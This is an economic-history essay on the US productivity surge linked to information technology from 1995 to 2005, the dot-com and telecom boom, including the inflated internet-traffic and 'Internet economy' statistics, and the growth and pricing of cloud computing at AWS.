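After 1995 computer prices fell faster, American businesses bought much more computing, and labour productivity began to grow about twice as fast as it had in the previous two decades. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, the usual measure, grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995, an average calculated from the shorter periods in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. The annual figures in the Bureau's *Labor productivity growth* average 3.1 per cent for 1996–2004 and 1.4 per cent for 2005–18. Nine years at the faster rate left output per hour about 16 per cent higher in 2004 than it would have been on the old trend. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2017) puts the fall in productivity growth after 2004 at 1.9 percentage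 points for the business sector as a whole. Growth seems to have picked up again in the 2020s. A press article quoted by Human Progress describes the past five years or so as the fastest in about two decades.

The official growth accounts use slightly different periods. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, labour productivity growth rises from 1.7 per cent a year in 1981–97 to 3.3 per cent in 1997–2005. Total factor productivity contributed 1.0 percentage point of the increase and capital per hour 0.6. According to the Bureau's *MFP, output, and combined inputs*, output growth barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.7 per cent a year, while growth in combined labour and capital inputs slowed from 2.9 to 2.0 per cent.

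### Making information technology and using it

Growth accountants separate two ways information technology (IT) raised productivity. Firms that bought it gave their workers more equipment and software, and firms that made it became much more efficient.

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, used the method of their 1994 study to measure the effect of using IT. By 1997 a dollar's worth of personal computers had to earn 68 cents a year to be worth buying, half of it to cover the fall in computer prices. On this basis, hardware's share of business income rose from 1.4 per cent in 1991–95 to 1.8 per cent in 1996–99. Over the same periods, growth in the quality-adjusted stock of hardware rose from 17.5 to 36 per cent a year. Hardware's contribution to output growth rose from 0.24 to 0.62 percentage points a year, mostly because the stock was growing faster.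 The income share, the part that sales figures can indicate, rose by less than a third.

Oliner and Sichel used prices to estimate how much IT production added to productivity growth. If chip prices plunge while chipmakers pay much the same as other firms for labour and equipment, the chipmakers must be getting more output from their inputs to stay in business. On this basis, total factor productivity in semiconductors grew 45 per cent a year in 1996–99, twice the rate of 1991–95. Semiconductors were only 0.9 per cent of business output, but they still added about 0.41 percentage points a year to productivity growth (0.009 × 45). Weak demand could also have pushed prices down, but Oliner and Sichel found that the profit margin of Intel, the largest chipmaker, had risen from 20 to 25 per cent, which suggests that costs were falling.

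Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, made similar calculations with a broader measure of the economy that includes housing and consumer durables. They also summarise a 2000 paper by Jorgenson and Stiroh. The table gives all three sets of estimates in percentage points a year. The last column is calculated by subtraction, and Jorgenson and Stiroh's total is inferred from their finding that IT accounted for about 55 per cent of growth.

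| Study | Period | Labour productivity growth | Using IT | Making IT | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel | 1991–95 | 1.61 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Oliner and Sichel | 1996–99 | 2.66 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1995–98 | about 2.4 | about 0.7 | 0.64 | about 1.1 |
| Jorgenson and colleagues | 1973–95 | 1.49 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Jorgenson and colleagues | 1995–2000 | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.58 | 1.11 |
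| Jorgenson and colleagues | 2000–05 | 3.09 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 2.06 |

Oliner and Sichel attribute to IT about two-thirds of the 1.05-point rise in productivity growth in the late 1990s. Jorgenson and colleagues compare 1995–2000 with 1973–95 and attribute to IT 78 per cent of a 1.22-point rise. In both studies, the extra contribution from using IT was nearly twice that from making it. Both teams used the same method and largely the same government data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

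Estimates for computer hardware alone varied much more. Oliner and Sichel put its contribution to output growth in 1996–98 at 0.58 percentage points a year. Jorgenson and Stiroh's figure was 0.36, partly because they assumed that new equipment takes a year to become productive. Karl Whelan, at the Federal Reserve, obtained 0.82 by assuming that computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them. His colleague Michael Kiley obtained −0.27 for 1985–98 because he assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's normal work. In Kiley's model, the disruption outweighs the benefit for as long as the investment boom lasts, and computers add about half a point a year once it ends. Oliner and Sichel thought he overstated the disruption, since old computer systems also need a lot of support. But if Kiley was even partly right, rapid growth in sales can be a sign that a technology is disrupting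 work now and that its gains will come later.

### Did the gains reach the rest of the economy?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 1999 that the acceleration came entirely from making computers. Oliner and Sichel reproduce his calculation with revised data. Labour productivity in computer manufacturing grew by 25.1 per cent a year between 1972 and 1995 and by 35.1 per cent afterwards, while the industry's share of business output rose from 0.9 to 1.5 per cent. The increase in its contribution was

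(0.015 × 35.1) − (0.009 × 25.1) = 0.3 percentage points a year

Gordon estimated that the trend in national productivity growth had also risen by 0.3 points, which left no gain to attribute to the firms that used computers. He thought the rest of the acceleration was cyclical, since firms get more out of their existing staff when demand is strong. After the national accounts were revised in October 1999, he raised his estimate of the rise in trend to 0.5 points. That left 0.2 points for other causes, so his original conclusion no longer held.

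In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), Gordon found that trend growth in total factor productivity had slowed outside durable goods manufacturing, in 88 per cent of the private economy, despite the investment in computers. He accepted that more computing equipment per worker raised output per hour, but he could not find any spillover. Jorgenson and colleagues reply that standard theory predicts a rise in output per hour without spillovers when prices fall, because firms buy more of whatever has become cheaper. The absence of spillovers would still matter for long-run growth, because it would make computers a much weaker general-purpose technology than electricity.

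Kevin Stiroh, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested the claim with industry data in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002). He ranked industries by the share of their capital that was IT in 1995 and found that productivity growth then accelerated significantly more in the highest-ranked industries than in the others. Because the ranking used equipment the industries already had, this result can't simply reflect booming industries buying more computers. Almost all of the national acceleration came from industries that either made IT or used it intensively.

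Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth of the Brookings Institution studied services, where the economist William Baumol had expected productivity to grow more slowly than in manufacturing because so much of the work depends on people's time. In work that included the paper "Baumol's Disease Has Been Cured", they found that after 1995 labour productivity grew about as fast in services as in the rest of the economy, helped by gains in total factor productivity as well as by IT. This finding directly challenged Gordon, because services make up most of the economy outside durable goods.

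A 2001 McKinsey Global Institute study found that six industries, including retail, wholesale, securities trading and semiconductors, accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration. Gains and losses in other industries roughly cancelled out, though many of those industries had also bought a lot of computers. In retail, McKinsey gave much of the credit to Wal-Mart, whose large stores and efficient distribution forced competitors to improve.

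These results conflict less than they seem to. Retailers and wholesalers were among the heavier users of IT, so Stiroh's method would count their gains as gains in IT-using industries whatever the cause. Wal-Mart relied on computers to manage its stock, but its rivals could have bought similar systems. It seems likely that computers made the new methods possible and competition determined when other firms adopted them. If so, computer sales would have been a poor guide to when retail productivity would rise.

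The evidence that using IT raised productivity is weaker in manufacturing. Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Price (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, compared manufacturing industries that invested heavily in IT with those that did not, excluding computer makers. They found some evidence of faster productivity growth among heavy users, but it depended on how they measured IT and did not persist after the late 1990s. Where productivity did rise faster, output was falling relative to other industries and employment was falling faster still. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers made these industries more competitive, since cheaper production should help an industry sell more. These results do not contradict the findings on services, but they mean that the gains from using IT were much less general than a national average suggests.

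Online commerce was still too small to explain much of the acceleration. Oliner and Sichel used an aggressive estimate of $135 billion for American online sales in 1999. They assumed that selling online saved 10 per cent of resources, because books and CDs cost 9 to 16 per cent less online than in shops. The saving came to $15 billion, or 0.2 per cent of business output of about $7 trillion. Spread over 1996–99, it added well under 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

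### Faster growth after the spending stopped

Labour productivity growth rose from 2.70 per cent a year in 1995–2000 to 3.09 per cent in 2000–05, even though IT investment slumped after 2000. A forecaster who relied on IT investment would have expected productivity growth to slow. Jorgenson and colleagues report that the quantity of IT investment grew by 13.5 per cent a year in 1987–95, 22.2 per cent in 1995–2000 and 1.7 per cent in 2000–05, while prices fell by 3.3, 7.3 and 3.9 per cent a year. In money terms, spending therefore grew by about 10 per cent a year in the first period and about 13 per cent in the second, then shrank by about 2 per cent a year in the third.

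IT accounted for only 24 per cent of the increase in productivity growth between 1973–95 and 2000–05. Non-IT capital per hour contributed 0.49 percentage points, and total factor productivity outside the IT industries contributed 0.62. The contribution from non-IT capital was probably temporary. Business investment stagnated in these years, and capital per hour rose mainly because total hours worked had begun to fall slightly.

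The improvement in total factor productivity is harder to interpret. Jorgenson and colleagues suggest that it may have been cyclical, a result of stronger competition, or a delayed effect of the earlier IT boom. Susanto Basu and John Fernald found that total factor productivity growth was related to earlier growth in IT capital, which supports the delay explanation. The J-curve also implies that total factor productivity would improve once firms stopped increasing their spending on reorganisation, and Kiley's model predicts something similar.

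By 2004 Gordon was using data that showed faster total factor productivity growth outside the IT industries too, contrary to his earlier view, but he still expected the boom to fade. He argued that the late 1990s had benefited from one-time events, including the invention of the internet and the replacement of old systems before the year 2000. In 2006 he forecast productivity growth of 2.1 per cent a year over the next 25 years, one of the lowest forecasts at the time.

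Jorgenson and colleagues were more optimistic in 2007. They expected productivity to grow 2.5 per cent a year over the next decade, with a pessimistic scenario of 1.4 and an optimistic one of 3.0, and saw little evidence of a return to the slow rates of the 1970s and 1980s. The published version (Jorgenson and colleagues, 2008) lowered the central forecast to 2.4 per cent. Growth in the nonfarm business sector averaged just under 1.5 per cent in 2006–15, close to the pessimistic scenario, although their forecast covered a broader measure of the economy. Gordon's forecast was also too high for that decade, but he was closer on how long the boom would last.

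### Dating the slowdown

The slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008. Productivity growth averaged 1.7 per cent in 2005–07, compared with 3.1 per cent in the previous nine years. Fernald, at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, made the fullest case for this in a 2014 paper, and wrote a chapter called "The Rise and Fall of Exceptional U.S. Productivity Growth" for a book edited by Lindsey (2015). He dated the slowdown to around 2004 and found it concentrated in industries that made IT or used it intensively. Industries involved in the housing and lending boom did not explain it. We would expect this pattern if the gains from the IT boom had run out.

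The official growth accounts also suggest that weak investment was not the main cause of the slowdown. Labour productivity growth fell by 1.9 percentage points between 1997–2005 and 2005–18, and slower growth in total factor productivity accounted for 1.3 of those points. The financial crisis may still have made the slowdown worse. After a short rebound in 2009 and 2010, labour productivity growth averaged 0.8 per cent a year in 2011–18, lower than in the three years before the crisis. Some economists think that official figures missed gains from smartphones and free online services, but such errors could explain the slowdown only if they had grown.

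Fernald treats slow growth as normal and the IT boom as the exception. Whether that is right depends on the period chosen for comparison. Sheppard (2026), in *Productivity Growth*, gives an average of 2.2 per cent a year for the whole series, so growth after 2004 was well below the long-run average, as it had been between 1973 and 1995.

Observers at the time could hardly have seen from the official statistics that the boom was ending, because the published figures looked their best just then. In February 2005, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity growth in 2004* (2005) gave growth of 4.1 per cent for 2004 and an average of 4.3 per cent over three years, the best such period since 1948–51. A year later, the Bureau's *Productivity growth in 2005* (2006) put the three-year average at 3.7 per cent. The later series gives 2.9 per cent for 2004.

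### A short payoff after a long wait

Baily, Byrne and colleagues note in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that the IT productivity surge came about fifty years after the transistor and the basic principles of computer design. The surge began 44 years after the UNIVAC of 1951 and lasted nine years. Krugman calls its end disappointingly early.

The part of the boom that growth accountants attribute to IT was shorter still. Jorgenson and colleagues estimate that IT added 0.95 percentage points a year more to productivity growth in 1995–2000 than in 1973–95, close to the one-point standard for economy-wide impact. In 2000–05 it added 0.39 points more than in 1973–95. Over the ten years, this extra contribution raised output per hour by nearly 7 per cent. That gain was large, but it was a one-time rise in the level of productivity and did not permanently raise the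 growth rate.

Anyone who uses revenue to time an economic transformation therefore has to forecast when the effect will end as well as when it will begin. IT spending was a good signal at the start. It was growing rapidly in 1996, while the first official estimate of productivity growth for that year was only 0.8 per cent. The estimate was raised to 1.9 per cent a year later and stood at 2.7 per cent by 2007. Spending was a poor signal after the start, because it fell several years before productivity growth slowed. A forecaster who had extrapolated its growth in 1999 would have expected the gains to keep increasing.

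Official forecasters who waited for the productivity statistics were late to recognize both the acceleration and its end. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office projected productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year for the next decade and a deficit of $278 billion in 2007. In January 2001 it projected growth of 2.7 per cent a year and a 2007 surplus of $573 billion, with much of the improvement due to faster productivity growth. The investment boom was already over by then, and the productivity boom ended about four years later.

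## The dot-com and telecom boom, 1995 to 2002

Much of the technology spending that peaked in 2000 went into the internet. In 1995 the US government closed NSFNET, its long-distance network, and left the traffic to commercial carriers. That August Netscape, which made a popular web browser, went public, and the technology-heavy NASDAQ index closed the day at 1,005. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*, the index rose to 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 in September 2002, wiping out $4.4 trillion of market value.

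People who wanted to show how fast the internet was growing could choose between three kinds of revenue: users' spending on access and online purchases, advertisers' spending to reach those users, and sales of equipment and network capacity. The University of Texas, funded by the equipment maker Cisco Systems, added up all the revenue it could connect with the internet and called the total the "Internet economy".

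| United States, $ billion | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online advertising | 1.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Online retail sales | no official count | 5.3 (last quarter) | about 28 |
| Internet access | – | – | under 25 |
| Internet infrastructure | 115 | – | 75 (second quarter) |
| "Internet economy" | 301 | 523 | 830 |

The advertising figures come from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, and the retail figures from the Census Bureau. The last two rows come from the Texas study, which defined infrastructure very broadly. The largest total for 2000 is about a hundred times the smallest.

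### What users and advertisers paid

The Census Bureau published its first count of online retail sales in March 2000. Sales were $5.3 billion in the last quarter of 1999, or 0.64 per cent of all retail sales, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Digital Economy 2000* (2000). The count included the full price of the goods but left out travel and share trading, which were already selling well online.

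Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), then at AT&T's research laboratory, estimated in *Growth of the Internet* that Americans paid under $25 billion for internet service in 2000. They assumed that 60 million households paid $20 a month, or about $15 billion a year. Businesses paid considerably less. The whole telephone industry took in about $300 billion. Mobile phone companies had about 100 million American customers, compared with the internet's 150 million users, but took in $49 billion. Mobile calls generated about 1,500 terabytes of data a month, less than a tenth of the traffic on the internet's long-distance lines, so traffic was a very poor guide to what customers would pay.

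Internet access and advertising together earned about $33 billion in 2000, or 0.3 per cent of US GDP, five years after the internet became commercial. British railways had earned roughly 0.2 per cent of GDP at the same age. An internet industry of that size could not have contributed much directly to the productivity boom then under way.

### What the "Internet economy" counted

The Texas researchers surveyed 3,400 companies and sorted their internet revenue into the four layers described in Cisco's *Internet Economy Generates $507 billion and 2.3 Million Jobs* (1999). The infrastructure layer included network operators, internet service providers and makers of networking equipment, but also makers of personal computers. The applications layer covered software, consulting and training. The intermediary layer covered businesses such as web portals, online travel agents and stockbrokers. The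 commerce layer covered companies that sold their own products, of any kind, over the internet.

The commerce layer best shows why the total was so large. ClickZ's *Internet Pumps $507 Billion into US Economy* put it at 34.8 per cent of the $108 billion counted for the first quarter of 1999, or about $38 billion. The Census Bureau found only a seventh as much in the last quarter of that year, even though that quarter included Christmas. Most of the gap was probably trade between businesses. A company that switched from ordering its routers by telephone to ordering them on a website added their full price to the Internet economy, though only the ordering method had changed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* reports that Cisco's online sales rose from just over $100 million in 1996 to a rate of $3.2 billion a year by the end of 1997. Much of that increase must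 have come from customers who were already buying from Cisco.

The study also counted sales at several stages of production. Critics quoted in ClickZ's *Net Economy Casts Wide Net* compared this to valuing a loaf of bread by adding up the sales of the wheat, the flour and the bread. The researchers replied that they subtracted the overlap between layers and were not estimating GDP. This answers the criticism for revenue that belongs in two layers at once, but if a retailer buys a server and covers the cost through its prices, that cost could still be counted twice, in the server sale and in the retailer's own sales.

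Others treated the total as a share of the economy. Cisco's press release described the internet as "pumping" $507 billion into it, and HPCwire (2001) reported that internet companies would contribute $830 billion to it in 2000. That is about 8 per cent of GDP, twice the average weight of British railway receipts in 1850–70. The comparison with railways is misleading because a Domar weight, though it counts gross sales, applies to the industry whose efficiency is improving. The internet total included sales of books and computers ordered online, and the internet only made these somewhat cheaper to sell.

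Barua (2000), one of the researchers, wrote in *Measuring Internet's Temperature* that the internet accounted for no more than 1.5 per cent of an $8.5 trillion economy, or about $130 billion. That is a quarter of the $523 billion of revenue that his team had found for 1999. Presumably he was counting only value added, meaning sales minus purchases from other firms. He also wrote that the study began because audiences kept asking Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, for evidence as he travelled the world promoting the internet. A definition broad enough for the internet economy to overtake the airlines suited Cisco, which sponsored the study and sold internet equipment, but that doesn't make the survey wrong.

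### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

The most influential statistic of the boom was the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, traces the claim to Mike O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNET. UUNET belonged to the telephone company WorldCom and ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance lines that connect smaller networks. In 1997 the software company Inktomi published a white paper that attributed the estimate to O'Dell.

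The Commerce Department repeated the estimate in *The Emerging Digital Economy* in April 1998. The report credited UUNET on page 8, but its introduction stated without naming a source that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". The Associated Press then attributed the claim to the government. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. UUNET's chief operating officer was still telling the *Washington Post* in September 2000 that usage had doubled every three months for five years. Dreazen's *Wall Street Journal* article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* found that WorldCom was the only source for both the Commerce Department's figure and the FCC's.

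Coffman and Odlyzko had good measurements of NSFNET's traffic up to 1994. They had to estimate traffic for later years because the commercial carriers did not publish their data. The last column of the table is calculated from their 1996 figure.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
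| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Doubling every 100 days means growing more than twelvefold a year. Internet traffic grew about that fast for two years, from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, as web browsers and flat monthly charges brought in the public. It roughly doubled each year before and after that period. The claim was therefore more than a year out of date when the Commerce Department published it, and by 2000 it implied at least a thousand times more traffic than there was.

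Simple multiplication could have shown that Internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that if NSFNET traffic had grown that fast from 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 150 million American users would have been receiving about 5 million bits a second, day and night. Most people still connected through modems about a hundredth as fast. The correct growth rate was also public. In October 1998, when much of the spending on networks was still to come, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) put it at about 100 per cent a year in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*.

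UUNET seems to have confused traffic with capacity, the amount of data its lines could carry. In May 2000 O'Dell told an audience at Stanford that UUNET's capacity was doubling every four months. In an email at the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. If both growth rates were right, the share of the network in use was falling by three-quarters every year. WorldCom told Dreazen that it had meant capacity all along and had not intended to mislead anyone.

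New capacity did not always fill up, although many people believed it would and so thought the distinction between capacity and traffic did not matter. The British academic network JANET seemed to support this belief in May 1998, when it doubled the capacity of its link to America and announced that afternoon usage had nearly reached the new limit. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. The busier direction of the link had gone from nearly 60 per cent full on a working day to about 35 per cent.

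Experienced engineers at the large carriers knew that the claim was false but did not say so publicly. When Odlyzko asked members of the mailing list why, some said they had not wanted to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and others said the story had been useful when they asked their managers for money. The carrier Genuity kept quiet because customers might have concluded that it was losing market share. At smaller firms, many engineers believed the claim because their own traffic was growing rapidly, in one case a thousandfold in two years.

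At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met the managers of AT&T's internet service, who had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. He convinced them that it was only doubling. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the company was gaining market share, though it had thought it was losing it. Many at the meeting still seemed disappointed, because they had believed in the boom and a shrinking market share had been a good argument for a bigger budget.

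### How the boom paid for its own sales

More than a dozen companies built long-distance networks because they believed demand would keep growing rapidly. Their spending became revenue for equipment makers and construction firms, and that revenue looked like evidence of demand. Three practices strengthened this false impression.

Equipment makers lent new carriers money to buy their products, and Lucent and Nortel did so on a large scale. Suppose a manufacturer lends a carrier $100 million, and the carrier spends it on the manufacturer's switches. The manufacturer immediately reports $100 million in sales, but it has received only its own money back and now holds a loan to a young company with few customers. If the carrier fails three years later, the manufacturer writes off the loan, but its reported sales will have shown healthy growth in the meantime.

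Carriers also swapped capacity. Suppose one carrier sells another the right to use a fibre route for twenty years for $100 million, and buys the right to a different route from it for the same price, so that no net cash changes hands. If each carrier books its sale immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over twenty years, each reports revenue of $100 million, a cost of $5 million, and a profit of $95 million for the year. Some swaps made commercial sense, because each carrier got a route without having to build it. But the revenue was evidence only that two carriers had spare capacity. Global Crossing and Qwest both made such swaps, some of them with each other, and Qwest later had to restate its accounts.

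Venture capitalists and new shareholders funded the dot-coms, the young companies that did business on the web. An online shop that raised $10 million might spend $6 million on advertisements at a web portal, and the portal might spend $3 million of that on servers and software. The portal and its suppliers would report $9 million of sales between them before the shop had sold anything. According to the research firm IDC, companies invested 93 cents in infrastructure for every dollar of e-commerce revenue in 1998. That revenue was gross, and most of it had to pay for the goods, so customers can't have been financing the investment.

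The toy retailer eToys used investors' money to raise its sales. It sold toys for less than they cost it, on the theory that costs would fall once it was big. Its chief executive said that it was losing money fast "on purpose" to build its brand, and he claimed that revenue was growing 40 per cent a month. At that rate, monthly sales would multiply by 57 in a year. Goldfarb and Kirsch give its 1999 revenue as $30 million, which the established chain Toys "R" Us took in a single day. In February 2000 the stock market valued eToys at $7.7 billion, about 250 times its revenue and 35 per cent more than Toys "R" Us. It closed in March 2001, when investors would no longer cover its losses.

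After 2000 the loop reversed, as companies' spending cuts reduced one another's revenue. Online advertising, much of which dot-coms had bought from one another, fell from $8.1 billion in 2000 to about $6 billion in 2002. Cisco's sales fell by about 15 per cent in its 2002 financial year. Dreazen reported that the price of fibre bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65 per cent in each of the previous two years. At that rate, a carrier's revenue would have fallen by 30 per cent a year even if it had doubled the capacity it sold each year (2 × 0.35 = 0.70). Most of the long-distance data carriers went bankrupt, and the rest then had to compete with companies that had shed their debts in court and could charge even less.

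Only 2.7 per cent of the installed fibre was in use. That figure somewhat overstates the waste, because most of the cost of a cable is in the digging, so builders lay spare strands. But the carriers had borrowed assuming that customers would soon need far more of the fibre.

### Right about the internet, wrong about 2001

Investors in the late 1990s were betting both that the internet would become important to the economy and that this would happen within a few years, soon enough to repay the loans and justify the share prices.

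The time needed to fill the fibre depended heavily on the second forecast. With 2.7 per cent in use, demand had to grow 37-fold to fill the rest. If demand doubled every 100 days, that would have taken less than a year and a half. At the actual rate of one doubling a year, it would have taken a little over five years. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and by then an executive at WorldCom, thought that growth might slow to 40 per cent in 2003, which would have stretched the time to nearly eleven years. All of these estimates are too short, because better optical equipment let each strand carry more. Companies that owed interest every six months could not wait that long, though a patient owner might have.

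The Commerce Department's *The Emerging Digital Economy* opens its first chapter with Paul David's data on the slow spread of electricity, but then asserts that the digital revolution "is happening much more quickly". Its evidence was mostly about adoption. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people and television took 13, while the internet took four. But the delay David described came after adoption, while work was being reorganised, and fast adoption was weak evidence of how long that would take. By June 2000 the department had dropped "Emerging" from the title of the series because the digital economy "has now emerged", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet on Background for Digital Economy 2000 Report* (2000). In the same year the department reported that about two-thirds of American manufacturers were still not doing business electronically.

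Some of the long-range forecasts that the department collected in 1998 turned out well. Morgan Stanley had suggested in 1997 that online retail sales could reach $115 billion in five to eight years, and they reached it around 2006, a year or so late. The department thought one billion people might be online by 2005, which was about right. Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab had thought this might happen as early as 2000, when the actual number was about 300 million. The research firm Forrester forecast $8.1 billion of online advertising for 2002. Spending reached that level in 2000, but by 2002 it had fallen to a quarter below the forecast.

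The forecast that the internet would matter has held up. In 2017, online shops and mail-order companies sold over $545 billion of goods in the United States, and online advertising brought in about $106 billion. Together these equalled about 3.3 per cent of that year's GDP, although most of the retail figure is the cost of the goods themselves. Online sales are now about 16 per cent of American retail, up from 0.64 per cent at the end of 1999. The broadest measures still count generously. IAB's *Measuring the Digital Economy* (2025) counts 28.4 million American jobs that depend on the internet, including marketplace resellers and Uber drivers, compared with 3.1 million in the last Texas study.

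Online retail kept growing through the crash, from about 0.9 per cent of retail sales in 2000 to 1.4 per cent in 2002. Internet traffic also kept growing, but since 1997 it had grown much more slowly than investors believed, so their investments could fail without a collapse in traffic.

### Signs visible in 1999

An analyst in 1999 could have asked where a company's customers got their money. A household paid its $20 a month for internet access out of wages and would probably keep paying. A start-up bought advertising with its last round of funding, and a new carrier often bought switches with a loan from the seller. Equipment makers' accounts gave some indication of how much they had lent, and large portals could have told investors what share of their advertisers were unprofitable, but few investors insisted on knowing.

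Comparing use with capacity would also have helped. The traffic figures that Coffman and Odlyzko published in 1998 were rough, but they were inconsistent with networks growing eightfold a year. Bandwidth prices were a further check, because they were about to fall by two-thirds a year, which would not have happened in a real shortage. Investors in the Railway Mania had ignored similar figures.

The statistics also depended on who supplied or paid for them. WorldCom, which sold network capacity, supplied the figure for traffic growth, and Cisco, which sold routers, paid for the estimate of the Internet economy. Independent figures were much lower in both cases.

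Selling below cost was a more ambiguous sign. It would have warned investors about eToys, but Amazon was also losing a great deal of money in 1999, and its early losses led to a durable business. The two companies were hard to tell apart by revenue, which had grown extremely fast at both. Amazon's sales had risen from less than $16 million in 1996 to $148 million in 1997.

Venture capitalists had become less experienced. Those with less than five years in the business made 10 per cent of venture investments in 1990–94 and 40 per cent in 2000. Goldfarb and Kirsch think that an influx of novices makes a bubble more likely, and they test this claim on 58 innovations. If they are right, an analyst in 1999 had reason to think that venture funding was fragile, and that any revenue that depended on start-ups' spending was fragile too.

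Signs like these could identify revenue that was likely to fall, but not which markets would eventually be large. Online advertising showed nearly all of these signs in 1999. Its revenue fell by a quarter in two years, but by 2017 it was thirteen times its peak during the boom.

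## Cloud computing since 2006

Cloud computing means renting processing power, data storage or database software over the internet and paying according to use. Once internet connections were fast enough, businesses could do this instead of owning the computers they used. Amazon began selling cloud computing in 2006 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), which is still the largest provider. Cloud computing depends on virtualisation, software that divides one physical machine into several "virtual" ones so that many customers can share it.

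Neither virtualisation nor renting computer time was new. IBM had sold virtualisation on its large computers since the 1970s, and companies that rented out time on a central computer did well for decades until the personal computer ruined their business. People at first expected cloud computing mainly to cut costs. SCL's *Cloud Computing*, written soon after *The Economist*'s special report on the subject in October 2008, predicted significant savings because providers would keep their servers busier than ordinary firms did and buy equipment more cheaply.

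### Nine years without a revenue figure

Amazon first published AWS's revenue on 23 April 2015. Until then it had reported the division under "North America, Other", with smaller sums from advertising and credit cards, so outsiders could work out little more than an upper limit on its revenue. Sales in the first quarter of 2015 were $1.57 billion, 49 per cent more than a year earlier. That made an annual run rate of over $6 billion, which was roughly what analysts had estimated, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Reveals AWS Cloud Earnings for First Time* (2015). Fox Business' *Amazon's Quarterly Revenue Rises 15%, Shares Soar* quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, calling AWS a "$5 billion business", which is close to its sales over the previous twelve months.

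The table uses Amazon's annual accounts, the latest of them in Amazon (2026). The shares of GDP are calculated from them.

| Year | AWS sales ($ billion) | Sales as % of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4.6 | 0.03 |
| 2015 | 7.9 | 0.04 |
| 2016 | 12.2 | 0.07 |
| 2020 | 45.4 | 0.21 |
| 2025 | 128.7 | 0.42 |

Amazon has never published AWS's sales for 2011, five years after its launch. In 2016 they were less than 0.1 per cent of American GDP. In 2025, nineteen years after the launch, they were about the same share of American GDP as American electricity suppliers' income had been after twenty years. This comparison overstates AWS's relative size, because its sales are worldwide. Its 2025 sales were about 0.1 per cent of world GDP.

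No official statistics cover the whole cloud market. If AWS has about 30 per cent of it, as industry estimates commonly suggest, customers spent roughly $25 billion on rented computing in 2015 (about 0.03 per cent of world GDP) and $430 billion in 2025 (about 0.4 per cent). These figures exclude finished software sold by subscription, which some definitions include. The rapid growth of cloud computing was hardly visible in official data. The nearest US Census category, data processing and hosting, grew by only 8 per cent in 2015 and 10 per cent in 2016, while AWS grew by 70 and 55 per cent.

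### What happened to prices

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, built price indexes for AWS virtual machines, databases and storage. They collected old prices from the Internet Archive, including 4,079 for virtual machines. For virtual machines and databases, they ran a separate hedonic regression for each pair of adjacent quarters, so that the value of features such as memory could change over time, and linked the results. For storage, whose quality per unit hardly changes, the matched-model method was good enough.

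| Average price change per year | 2009–13 | 2014–16 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | −5.1% | −10.5% | −6.9% |
| Databases (from 2010) | −3.3% | −22.6% | −11.6% |
| Storage | −12.1% | −25.1% | −17.3% |

These averages somewhat understate the fall. The computing index halved between early 2009 and the end of 2016, a decline of about 9 per cent a year.

AWS's prices began falling faster in 2014, when Microsoft and Google started posting their own prices online, and Byrne and colleagues suspect that AWS was responding to the competition. Before then, the price of computing on AWS had fallen by only about 5 per cent a year, while the hedonic index for microprocessors that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel built fell by 43 per cent a year. Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, which also needs buildings, electricity and staff, but the gap is so wide that AWS probably kept some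 of the savings while it had little competition.

The indexes give rarely rented machines as much weight as popular ones, because providers don't publish how much they sell of each product. They also use the prices for customers who make no commitment, although regular customers get discounts. As firms moved more of their work to AWS and qualified for these discounts, the prices they paid probably fell faster than the indexes show. AWS's prices seem representative of the market, at least for computing. A presentation by Byrne shows Google's prices falling by 11.4 per cent a year in 2014–16.

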